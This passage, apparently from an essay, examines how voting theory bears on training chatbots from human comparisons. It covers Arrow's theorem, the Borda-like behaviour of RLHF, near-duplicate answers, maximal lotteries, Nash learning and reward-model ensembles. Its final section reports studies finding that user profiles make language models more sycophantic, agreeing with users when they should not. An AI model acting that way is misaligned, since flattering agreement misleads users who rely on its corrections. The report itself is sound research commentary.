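The least disruptive way to avoid Arrow's result is to restrict the preferences that the rule must handle. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. But the developer has to be right that people's preferences are single-peaked. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no way of lining up the options makes the three ballots in Condorcet's cycle single-peaked. Chatbot answers also differ in length, bluntness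 and many other respects, so there may be no way to line them up that makes people's preferences single-peaked. The developer could add a backup rule for preferences that aren't, but the combined procedure would then cover every profile and Arrow's theorem would apply to it.

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to ask how strongly people feel. Arrow used only rankings because, in his view, it "seems to make no sense to add" one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he overlooked grades. Suppose people grade each assisted-dying policy from "unacceptable" to "excellent", and the policy with the highest median grade wins. A policy's median depends only on its own grades, so adding a rival doesn't change it, provided people don't adjust their grades in response. This method requires "good" to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. It also leaves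 more room for dishonesty because, as Maskin points out, people can gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences even when there are only two options.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this route for AI. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the system's decisions. Alignment then becomes a problem of maximising total utility, and a developer can add limits on how much harm any individual or group may suffer. The paper applies the method to people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Total utility is meaningful only if different people's utilities can be compared, an assumption that Arrow rejected.

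Random selection can avoid the impossibility using only rankings. A developer could draw one of the 100 people at random and adopt that person's ranking. The result is always transitive and respects unanimity. The chance that R ranks above N depends only on how many people prefer R to N, and everyone has the same chance of deciding. But the chatbot would refuse to discuss assisted dying with probability 40%, recommend a course of action with probability 35%, and give a neutral summary with probability 25%. The neutral summary would be the least likely result even though it would win any head-to-head vote. Maximal lotteries avoid this by basing the probabilities on head-to-head majorities, and would choose the neutral summary every time.

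### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Maskin proposes weakening independence, which he considers too strict because it prevents a rule from treating rankings as evidence of how strongly people feel. Suppose, using his numbers, that 45 people rank the assisted-dying policies N, R, A and 55 rank them A, N, R. The Borda count gives N 145 points, A 110 and R 45, so N wins. If the 45 people move R to last place, A wins by 155 points to 145. Nobody has changed how they rank N against A, so the Borda count violates independence.

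But the change could be reasonable. When the 45 people ranked R between N and A, they gave some evidence of a big gap between N and A. Maskin proves that, for an observer with no prior information distinguishing the options, the expected gap between two options is larger when a third lies between them.

His weaker condition therefore requires the collective order of two options to stay the same only when each person keeps the two in the same order and keeps the same number of options between them. Plurality still fails this condition in the Republican example, because Rubio's supporters never put him between Kasich and Trump. Instant runoff fails it too.

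Maskin combines this condition with unrestricted domain, anonymity, versions of May's neutrality and positive responsiveness, a technical continuity condition, and *ranking consistency*. Ranking consistency means that if several groups separately arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option also comes top when the groups combine. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions.

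Maskin's proof assumes infinitely many voters, but later work has largely removed that limitation. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the outcome. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finite groups choosing among more than three options. For exactly three options, however, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy Maskin's weaker independence and other sensible criteria but differ greatly from the Borda count.

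A bigger problem is that losing options can still decide the outcome. When the 45 people rank refusal second, for example, N wins only because refusal is on the list. Maskin's argument that his condition prevents spoilers covers only options that some voters rank first. A developer who preferred neutral summaries could therefore get them by adding the right losing option. This is a serious worry for chatbots because developers choose which answers raters compare.

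The Borda count also brings back comparisons between people. One person who ranks N two places above A cancels out two people who rank A one place above N. Maskin acknowledges this and notes that no single axiom of his contains such comparisons, which arise only from the axioms together.

Weakening independence does not have to lead to Borda. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken it differently and, with five other axioms, arrive at Split Cycle. This method starts from head-to-head majorities and discards the narrowest victory in each cycle. The old dispute between Borda and Condorcet thus becomes one about which part of independence to keep. Maskin's result still gives RLHF a better defence than Mishra's argument suggests, because it provides a principled justification for RLHF's Borda-like ranking, at least where everyone ranks the same fixed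 list of answers.

### When only a sample votes

Arrow assumed that the rule would have everyone's full rankings, but AI developers don't have these. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) instead models collective choice from a random sample, drawn from a large population and a large set of issues. Each item in the sample is one person's ranking of the outcomes on one issue. From the sample, the rule must produce a collective ranking for every issue, including issues that nobody in the sample considered. It can choose only from a limited set of candidates, such as the behaviours that a particular language model can learn.

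For yes-or-no issues the results are encouraging. Qiu measures success by the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with the collective answer on a randomly chosen issue. The rule picks the candidate that agrees with the most judgments in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, it comes within 2ε of the best achievable success rate if the number of judgments *n* satisfies

*n* ≥ (*c*/ε²) · *V* · (log *V* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

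Here *c* is a constant, and *V* is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers, which measures how flexible they are. Halving the tolerated error takes at least four times as many judgments. A more flexible model also needs more judgments, because it can fit the quirks of the sample instead of the views of the population.

Arrow's problem returns when each issue has three or more outcomes. Qiu restates unanimity and independence to hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. A third condition, convergence, requires the rule to settle on one order for any two outcomes on which the population isn't evenly split. If the candidates include every combination of rankings, no rule satisfies all three conditions. The result doesn't need a separate condition against dictators, because the rule doesn't distinguish between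 people.

In the proof, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks and assumes that everyone within a block has the same preferences. An odd number of blocks can't split evenly, so convergence forces the rule to settle on a definite ranking. Each block then acts as a single voter, and Arrow's theorem applies. Recruiting more raters makes the sample more accurate but can't remove this conflict.

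Limiting the candidates can sometimes avoid the impossibility. Qiu imagines a jury that recommends acquittal, community service or prison for two burglars, one of whom stole $5,000 and the other $50,000. The jury refuses to punish the smaller theft more harshly. Moving a lighter sentence up the ranking for the smaller theft never breaks this constraint, but moving a harsher one up might. In an unrelated fraud case, the jury may rank the three sentences in any order. Qiu proves that the impossibility holds whenever, on at least one issue, the moves that never break a constraint form a loop through three or more outcomes, as they do in the fraud case. When there is no such loop, Qiu shows only that some sets of candidates allow a satisfactory rule, and leaves open whether all do.

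Qiu suggests that language models have similar built-in constraints, such as a tendency to treat similar cases alike or to fall back on a default answer. These might rule out loops on some questions. But if, on assisted dying, a chatbot could learn to rank refusing, summarising and recommending in any order, whatever it does on other topics, that one issue would be enough for the impossibility result to hold.

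## Which voting rule is built into training on human comparisons?

Maskin's defence of the Borda count matters for AI because developers already use something close to it. An and Du point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that developers do this even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

The reason lies in the *Bradley-Terry model*, the formula developers usually use to turn comparisons into scores. If *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers *y* to another answer *z* as

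P(*y* over *z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. This is the same as minimising a *loss*, a measure of how badly the scores fit, which adds up the following term over all the comparisons in the data:

log(1 + exp(*r*(loser) − *r*(winner))).

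The term is close to zero when the rater's preferred answer scores far above the other, and it increases steadily as the other answer's lead grows.

When raters hold different views, there may be no scores that match the observed choices, and the best fit is a compromise.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose a developer knows what share of people prefer each answer in every pair of answers to one prompt, compares all pairs equally often, and can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores then rank the answers by Borda count.

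Call the share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative its *win rate*, and count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. If the developer raises the score of *y* slightly, the loss changes in proportion to

(predicted win rate of *y*) − (actual win rate of *y*).

At the best fit, no small change can reduce the loss, so this difference is zero for every answer. The predicted win rate of an answer always rises with its score. So one answer scores higher than another exactly when its actual win rate is higher. Ranking by win rate is the same as ranking by Borda count, because an answer earns one Borda point each time a ballot places it above another answer.

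In the example of the 100 people who ranked three policies on assisted dying, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for refusing (R), 0.2 for recommending (A) and 0.6 for the neutral summary (N).

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N over A | 65% | 60% |
| N over R | 60% | 65% |
| A over R | 60% | 55% |

Every prediction is wrong by five percentage points, but each option's average against its two rivals is the same in both columns: 62.5% for N, 47.5% for A and 40% for R.

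The last step of training can turn these modest differences into a model that almost always gives the same answer. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × score), where a larger β means the model is optimised harder for the score. If the three policies start out equally likely, their probabilities with β = 1 become 45% for N, 30% for A and 25% for R. With β = 10, the probability of N is 98%, although only a quarter of the people ranked it first.

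Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with strong but narrower support. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. The Borda count can also reject the favourite of an outright majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five people rank blue first.

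The mathematics is much older than RLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equality of predicted and actual win rates appears in work Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Both derivations assumed that people's choices follow the formula. Anderson and colleagues stated the link with the Borda count in roughly its present form in 2009, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF.

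### Majority labels give Copeland's rule

Some developers collect several judgments on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this deliberately and treat the minority's judgments as noise.

Fitting the same loss to majority verdicts produces Copeland's rule instead of the Borda count. Every share in the data is either 0 or 1, so an answer's win rate is the proportion of head-to-head majority votes it wins. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the resulting ranking respects unanimity and always puts a Condorcet winner first, as long as the developer has everyone's full rankings and can score each answer freely. In the colour example, blue would win.

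When an answer wins every vote, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so no finite score is best. The usual remedy is a small penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, an answer's actual win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a small multiple of its score, so the answers stay in the same order.

Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so 51 against 49 counts as much as 99 against 1. If 51 people rank the assisted-dying policies R, N, A and 49 rank them N, A, R, the neutral summary wins on the raw comparisons, but refusal wins on the majority labels. A developer could easily mistake replacing raw comparisons with majority labels for routine data cleaning.

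### Near-copies of an answer

Because the Borda count violates independence, adding a paraphrase to the list can change the winner. Suppose 60 people prefer answer X to answer Y, and 40 prefer Y to X. If the developer then adds Y′, a slightly clumsier version of Y that everyone ranks just below it, the winner changes from X to Y.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
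| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | X | Y | Y′ |
| 40 | Y | Y′ | X |

X now gets 120 points and Y gets 140, so the minority's answer wins even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Y gets a point from each of the 100 people because they all rank it above its paraphrase, while only 60 people rank X above the paraphrase.

With majority labels, X would still win, since it beats both versions. But copies can still change the result under Copeland's rule. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all three tie with one win each. Adding a slightly worse copy of Y gives X and Y a second win each, so Z no longer ties for first.

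This matters for chatbots because language models can express one answer in many ways. Developers can easily remove exact copies but have more trouble catching paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer in the data often reflects how the developer sampled and filtered answers as much as what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies of an answer can change the standard fit, and they propose giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others. They treat all possible answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

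In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy beside the third answer, the first two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third answer and its copy share the remaining 0.42.

For example, suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, 25 rank them Y, X, Z, and 15 rank them Y, Z, X. X wins the Borda count by 145 points to Y's 140. Now add a paraphrase of Z so close to the original that people split evenly between the two. Y wins by 240 to 230, because all 100 people prefer Y to the paraphrase but only 85 prefer X to it. If Z and its paraphrase each count half, X leads by 145 to 140 again.

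Reweighting depends on the even split. Procaccia and colleagues assume that each rater values similar answers almost equally and chooses between them almost at random. In the example with Y′, everyone preferred Y to Y′, however slightly. Giving Y and Y′ half of X's weight each would still leave Y ahead, with a weighted win rate of 57.5% to X's 55%. Raters who consistently prefer the shorter or tidier of two paraphrases could cause this problem in practice, so removing duplicates can still help even with reweighting.

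Procaccia and colleagues also tested their method on descriptions of Paris. A small OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the reweighted method, the averages hardly changed. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it isn't evidence of how common the problem is in real data.

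Reweighting also requires a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can favour some answers. Two replies on assisted dying might use nearly the same words but recommend opposite courses of action. If the measure places them close together, each loses weight, even though they differ on exactly what people disagree about. A reply unlike any other gets a large weight, even if it is merely strange. Procaccia and colleagues got similar results in the Paris test when they changed the boundaries of the space, which is encouraging, but a developer still has to decide which answers count as close.

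### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since an answer that everyone prefers to another gets more points. A reward model that could score each answer independently would do the same. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing a parameter to correct one score changes many others, and the model may not give the higher score to an answer that everyone prefers.

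*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can reverse a unanimous preference. The paper studies *linear* reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. The developer fits only the weights.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy explain the failure with a case that needs just one rater. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, measured relative to answer *b*:

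| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The rater cares five times as much about warmth as about detail, and so prefers *a* to *c* and *c* to *b*. Suppose also that the squares of the model's weights must add up to 1. The best fit then puts almost all the weight on detail. Answer *a* has much more detail than either of the others, so a large weight on detail makes the model assign a high probability to the rater's choice in two of the three comparisons. Answers *b* and *c* are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss. The model therefore scores *c* below *b*, even though the only rater prefers *c*.

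With one rater and no limit on the weights, a developer could avoid this by making both weights larger. Disagreement among raters acts as a limit, because a large gap between the scores of two disputed answers produces a large loss on the judgments of raters who prefer the lower-scored answer. The best-fitting weights therefore stay moderate. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a budget. Frequent comparisons, and comparisons between very different answers, have the most influence on how that budget is divided between the weights.

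Ge and colleagues' example has six answers in three close pairs. A majority ranks them *a*, *a*′, *b*, *b*′, *c*′, *c*, and everyone else ranks them *c*′, *c*, *b*′, *b*, *a*′, *a*. Everyone prefers *c*′ to *c*, but the best-fitting linear model scores *c* higher. The result holds for a broad class of losses besides Bradley-Terry. Any linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair can also violate unanimity.

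A different proposed procedure requires the final ranking to respect every unanimous preference. Among the rankings that meet this requirement and that a linear model can produce, it chooses one that puts the answer with the best Copeland score first, then the best remaining answer second, and so on. It also ranks an answer first whenever a majority of people do. But it means replacing the usual training method with a series of small optimisation problems.

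### Would a bigger reward model help?

Hollender and Kraiczy show that models somewhat richer than linear ones can fail too. One result covers scores that are polynomials of the features, for any fixed maximum degree. Another covers neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, when the parameters have a suitable upper limit. Both results need only two features and three raters.

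The failures require more answers as the model becomes more flexible. The polynomial example uses 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A chatbot has effectively unlimited possible answers, so it could still meet this requirement. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that deeper networks and transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots, can fail in the same way.

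They also show that better comparison data can restore unanimity for linear models. Each comparison can be pictured as an arrow from one answer to the other in the space of features. If the arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two raters have different priorities, the best-fitting linear model respects every unanimous preference, even for comparisons that are not in the data.

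Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Even then, coverage isn't enough unless the lengths are also equal. The result also doesn't guarantee that the model follows majorities, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should. If two groups have different priorities, strict majority rule requires the model to switch completely from one group's priorities to the other's when the first group's share falls below 50%.

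They argue that unanimity matters most when a developer trains on written principles and treats each one as a voter. A large group of raters will rarely agree completely, but one answer could easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another. A reward model that scored that answer lower would be plainly wrong.

### The case for RLHF

These theorems seem hard to reconcile with how well RLHF has worked. Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. Developers usually pay for one judgment on each pair of answers, because a second would double the cost. If exactly one rater judges each pair of answers to a prompt, every share is 0 or 1, as with majority labels. If the developer can also score each answer freely, the fit follows Copeland's rule and puts any Condorcet winner first.

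The theorem is correct, but here the "majority" on each pair is a single person. If, for each comparison, we randomly pick one of the five people who ranked colours, red always beats green, so it wins both its comparisons whenever it beats blue, which happens 40% of the time. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and the remaining 24% produce a cycle. Red is therefore more likely to come first, even though blue is the group's Condorcet winner.

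The assumption also becomes less realistic when a reward model generalises across prompts. If thousands of prompts involve nearly the same choice and a different rater judges each one, the model in effect averages their judgements. The shares then fall between 0 and 1 again, and the result should move back towards the Borda count.

Sometimes one person judges all the answers to a prompt. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. If the developer could give each answer any score, the scores would reproduce that person's ranking.

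Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour "largely incidental" and a product of cost constraints. They also prove that collecting one judgment per pair doesn't guarantee unanimity, partly because a rater's own judgments may form a cycle.

A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that raters often agree. If 95% of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the Borda count and Copeland's rule will both usually favour the correct answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that even when people disagree, RLHF can produce a model whose average usefulness to them is close to the best possible, provided that the answers in the training data resemble those the model gave before RLHF. This claim is about average benefit, so it is compatible with RLHF's failure to satisfy particular axioms.

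### How far the theorems reach

The Borda result assumes that a reward model can score every answer separately, and the unanimity results assume that its capacity is limited. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect these results by asking which answers a model can tell apart. They split the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid into two parts. One part comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other comes from preferences that no set of scores can express, such as cycles.

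In the Condorcet cycle where R beats N, N beats A and A beats R, each majority is two thirds of the vote. If a reward model's features don't distinguish R from N, it must score them equally, so it misses the majority for R. If its features distinguish all three policies, no scores can reproduce the cycle, and the best it can do is score all three equally. More detailed features therefore remove errors caused by treating different policies as the same, but they expose more cycles that the scores can't represent.

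Dong and colleagues found this pattern in synthetic data and in three real datasets, covering jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, probably because of practical limits on fitting, since a perfectly fitted model with nested features could ignore any extra detail that didn't help. Dong and colleagues also extend the analysis to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

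The Borda count is therefore a good first approximation to what standard training does when people disagree, but it doesn't exactly describe any real reward model. Near-copies are probably the most practical concern, because language models produce them routinely. The unanimity failures are less certain to matter. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and their proof holds the features fixed, whereas developers often train the features along with the scores. A developer could test for such failures by setting aside pairs of answers on which every rater agreed and counting how often the reward model ranks them the other way.

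## What can be done when people stay divided?

When majorities cycle, every answer a developer could choose loses to some other answer. Even without a cycle, a winner with 51% support can leave the other 49% with nothing. The two main alternatives to choosing one answer for everyone are to train one system that varies its answers at random and to offer several systems or modes for people with different views.

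### Choosing by lottery

Suppose 100 people rank the three assisted-dying policies: refuse (R), neutral summary (N) and recommend (A).

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | R | N | A |
| 40 | N | A | R |
| 35 | A | R | N |

R beats N by 60 to 40, N beats A by 65 to 35, and A beats R by 75 to 25. As fractions of the 100 people, the *margins* are 0.2 for R over N, 0.3 for N over A and 0.5 for A over R.

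A *maximal lottery* chooses among options at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. A lottery's average margin over a rival is the mean of its options' margins over that rival, weighted by their probabilities, with defeats counted as negative. For a maximal lottery, this average is never below zero. In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so R gets 0.3, N gets 0.5 and A gets 0.2.

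- Against R, N loses by 0.2 and A wins by 0.5. The average is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.
- Against N, R wins by 0.2 and A loses by 0.3. The average is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.
- Against A, R loses by 0.5 and N wins by 0.3. The average is 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.

Any rival lottery just mixes these three options, so it can't do better than a draw either.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. The majority's answer X therefore still wins when the clumsy paraphrase Y′ is added, because X beats both Y and Y′. Under the Borda count, adding Y′ let the minority's answer win. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that exact copies never affect the result, but near-copies can. If 51 of the 100 people slightly preferred a paraphrase of N to the original, and nothing else differed, the paraphrase would take all of N's probability. That particular change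 is harmless because users would get the same content.

Maximal lotteries can also give odd results. A wins the Borda count here, with 110 points to N's 105 and R's 85, but the lottery gives it the lowest probability. An option's probability can also rise when it loses support. If ten of the people who rank the policies R, N, A moved N to last place, N's margin over A would fall to 0.1, but its probability would rise from 50% to 62.5%. N gains because the change strengthens A, and A beats R, the only policy that beats N. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a failure of *monotonicity*, the axiom that moving an option up people's rankings never lowers its probability.

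### Nash learning from human feedback

Chatbots have too many possible answers for a developer to calculate a lottery over all of them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training a language model towards such a lottery instead. The method replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It doesn't score answers separately, so it can represent a cycle.

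The method looks for the policy π that does best against its most successful rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′, averaged over prompts. In the corresponding game, two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred answer. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing policy. Both players have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. For a single prompt, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, this is equivalent to having an average margin of at least zero against any rival, so the policy is a maximal lottery over answers.

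Developers approximate the equilibrium through *self-play*. The model and an opponent each write an answer. The preference model compares them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that win. In one version by Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. In another, it is based on an average of the model's past parameters. The opponent changes as the model does, so the model can't succeed just by beating one fixed competitor.

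*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons of red, green and blue for each set of preferences. When preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, self-play produced a model that named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model always named the same one. When three of five simulated people ranked blue first, the self-play model named blue almost every time. These tests confirm that the theory works for one question with three one-word answers, but they don't establish how close self-play gets to a maximal lottery over long answers.

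Nash learning also limits how much average benefit people can lose in the worst case. Munos and colleagues instead emphasise that small changes in opinion have small effects. In their example, three types of people have preferences that form a cycle. If the types are almost equally common, a tiny change in their numbers makes a fully optimised RLHF model switch from one answer to another, but the Nash policy keeps giving each answer about a third of the time. This stability depends on the cycle. Kim and colleagues point out that with two answers and a nearly even split, Nash learning also gives the majority's answer every time.

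### How often would answers form a cycle?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, barring ties, Nash learning mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. The case for using Nash learning to preserve minority views therefore depends partly on how often majority preferences form cycles.

There are six ways to rank three answers. In the paper's simulation, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produced a cycle. For raters who rank answers at random, the paper also shows how quickly the risk grows. With at least three such raters, the probability of a cycle among *n* answers is at least

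1 − *c*₁ exp(−*c*₂*n*),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants.

The paper extends this result to the *Luce model*, in which some answers tend to rank higher than others. Each answer has a weight, and each rater builds a ranking from the top by drawing answers with probabilities proportional to their weights. If N, R and A have weights 3, 2 and 1, a rater puts N first half the time. When N is first, R comes second two thirds of the time. The bound keeps the same form if all weights stay within fixed limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of answers, *n*, grows. With three raters, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many answers make a winner about ten times less likely.

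The cycles in these results arise because a few raters are a noisy sample and have many answers to disagree about, so the results don't show that public opinion is usually cyclical. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random person prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is a form of the Bradley-Terry formula. In a large enough population, the answer with the greatest weight would therefore almost certainly beat every other. Asking more people would be a better remedy for the cycles than a lottery.

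Groups with opposed values could produce cycles in a large population too. But Todd and Volić found almost none in political elections, so developers should check for cycles in their own data before designing a system to handle them.

### Is it acceptable to answer a moral question by chance?

A maximal lottery may be fair to the groups in a cycle, but each user sees only one draw. In the example above, someone who asked about assisted dying would get a refusal 30% of the time, a neutral summary 50% and a recommendation 20%. Two people in the same situation could get different answers for no reason related to either of them.

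Users could also keep asking. If the chatbot makes a fresh draw each time, the chance of three refusals in a row is under 3%, and the chance of at least one recommendation in three attempts is 49%. People who want the chatbot to refuse, perhaps to protect vulnerable users, would therefore gain very little from a random refusal. The developer could draw once and apply the result to everyone, but the system would then no longer reflect the division of opinion.

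Moral advice also needs reasons. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was poorly justified. A model could give good reasons for whichever answer it drew, but those reasons wouldn't explain why it gave that answer instead of another.

Drawing lots is easier to defend when people have equal claims to something they can't share, such as the last place on a course. But a chatbot can explain both sides of the assisted-dying debate to everyone. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, recommend random sampling mainly for creative work, such as stories and images. They think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer on highly contested issues. This seems right, although chance could still decide smaller matters, such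 as which side's arguments come first.

### Keeping several reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues would replace the single reward model with a small *ensemble* of weighted reward models. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that rank the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the cyclic example, three reward models would be enough, one for each ranking, with weights 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35.

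Developers need only the share of raters who preferred each answer, not the raters' identities or demographic groups. But those shares can't reveal which groups exist. If half the people rank the policies R, N, A and the other half rank them A, N, R, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them N, A, R and the other half rank them R, A, N. Yet nobody in the first population ranks the neutral summary (N) first, while half of the second population does. The reward models in an ensemble may therefore not represent any real group's views.

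Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, assuming P ≠ NP. An approximately calibrated ensemble can be small, because the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error allowed. In practice, the researchers train one reward model on the observed shares, then train each new one on the errors that remain.

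They tested this method on four datasets using Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. Ensembles of two to four reward models often predicted the split among raters better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. The gains levelled off at around six models. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because always siding with the majority amounts to predicting 100% agreement, and the average majority in one dataset was only 63%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can predict a close split, though the policy trained on it may still collapse to one answer.

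The developer then uses each reward model in the ensemble to train a separate language model. The developer can show users all the models' answers, merge the answers into a consensus statement, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random. The developer can also drop reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that this has a limited effect on calibration. Dropping them could remove a model that encourages cruelty, but also one that reflects the views of a small religious minority.

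### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim and colleagues want each group's influence to match its size. Ideally, each answer's probability would equal the share of people who rank it first, as if the developer picked a person at random and used their favourite. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares, as the two tied populations show, but they do set upper limits. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed the lowest share of votes it gets against any rival. The method makes each answer's probability proportional to this limit.

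In the cyclic example, the lowest shares are 25% for R, 40% for N and 35% for A. They add up to 100%, so the method reproduces the first-choice shares exactly. It matches them less closely in the original assisted-dying example, where the first-choice shares were 40% for R, 35% for A and 25% for N. The lowest shares there are 40% for R, 60% for N and 35% for A, which give probabilities of 30%, 44% and 26%. N, the neutral summary, gets far more than its first-choice share, while R and A each get about three quarters of theirs.

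Proportional influence is incompatible with always choosing the Condorcet winner. If 51 people prefer X and 49 prefer Y, Condorcet's principle gives X a probability of 100% and Y none. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that moves the method gradually from proportional influence towards a single winner.

The researchers tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With the most proportional setting, every film got at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while RLHF gave some films nothing. But people preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The method also worked less well when they used it to fine-tune a small language model. In a synthetic test about favourite colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its proportional share.

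Variety has some value of its own for films, but on assisted dying, proportional influence doesn't give each person the kind of answer they want. If a quarter of users want refusals, everyone gets a refusal a quarter of the time, including people who want a recommendation.

### Does personalisation harm users or other people?

Personalisation could give all 100 people in the cyclic example their first choice. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) argued that language models were likely to become more personalised, and proposed governing them through three tiers of restrictions and requirements. Popular chatbots already let users supply custom instructions or personal information.

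One risk is that the chatbot starts telling users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) put a matching user profile just before a question that tested for *sycophancy*, or undue agreement with the user. All 14 models tested became more likely to agree when they shouldn't. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked profiles built from users' past conversations to more agreement, although information about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. The problem therefore seems common but avoidable. A model can adapt its tone and examples to a user while still correcting mistakes and, in political discussions, introducing other views.

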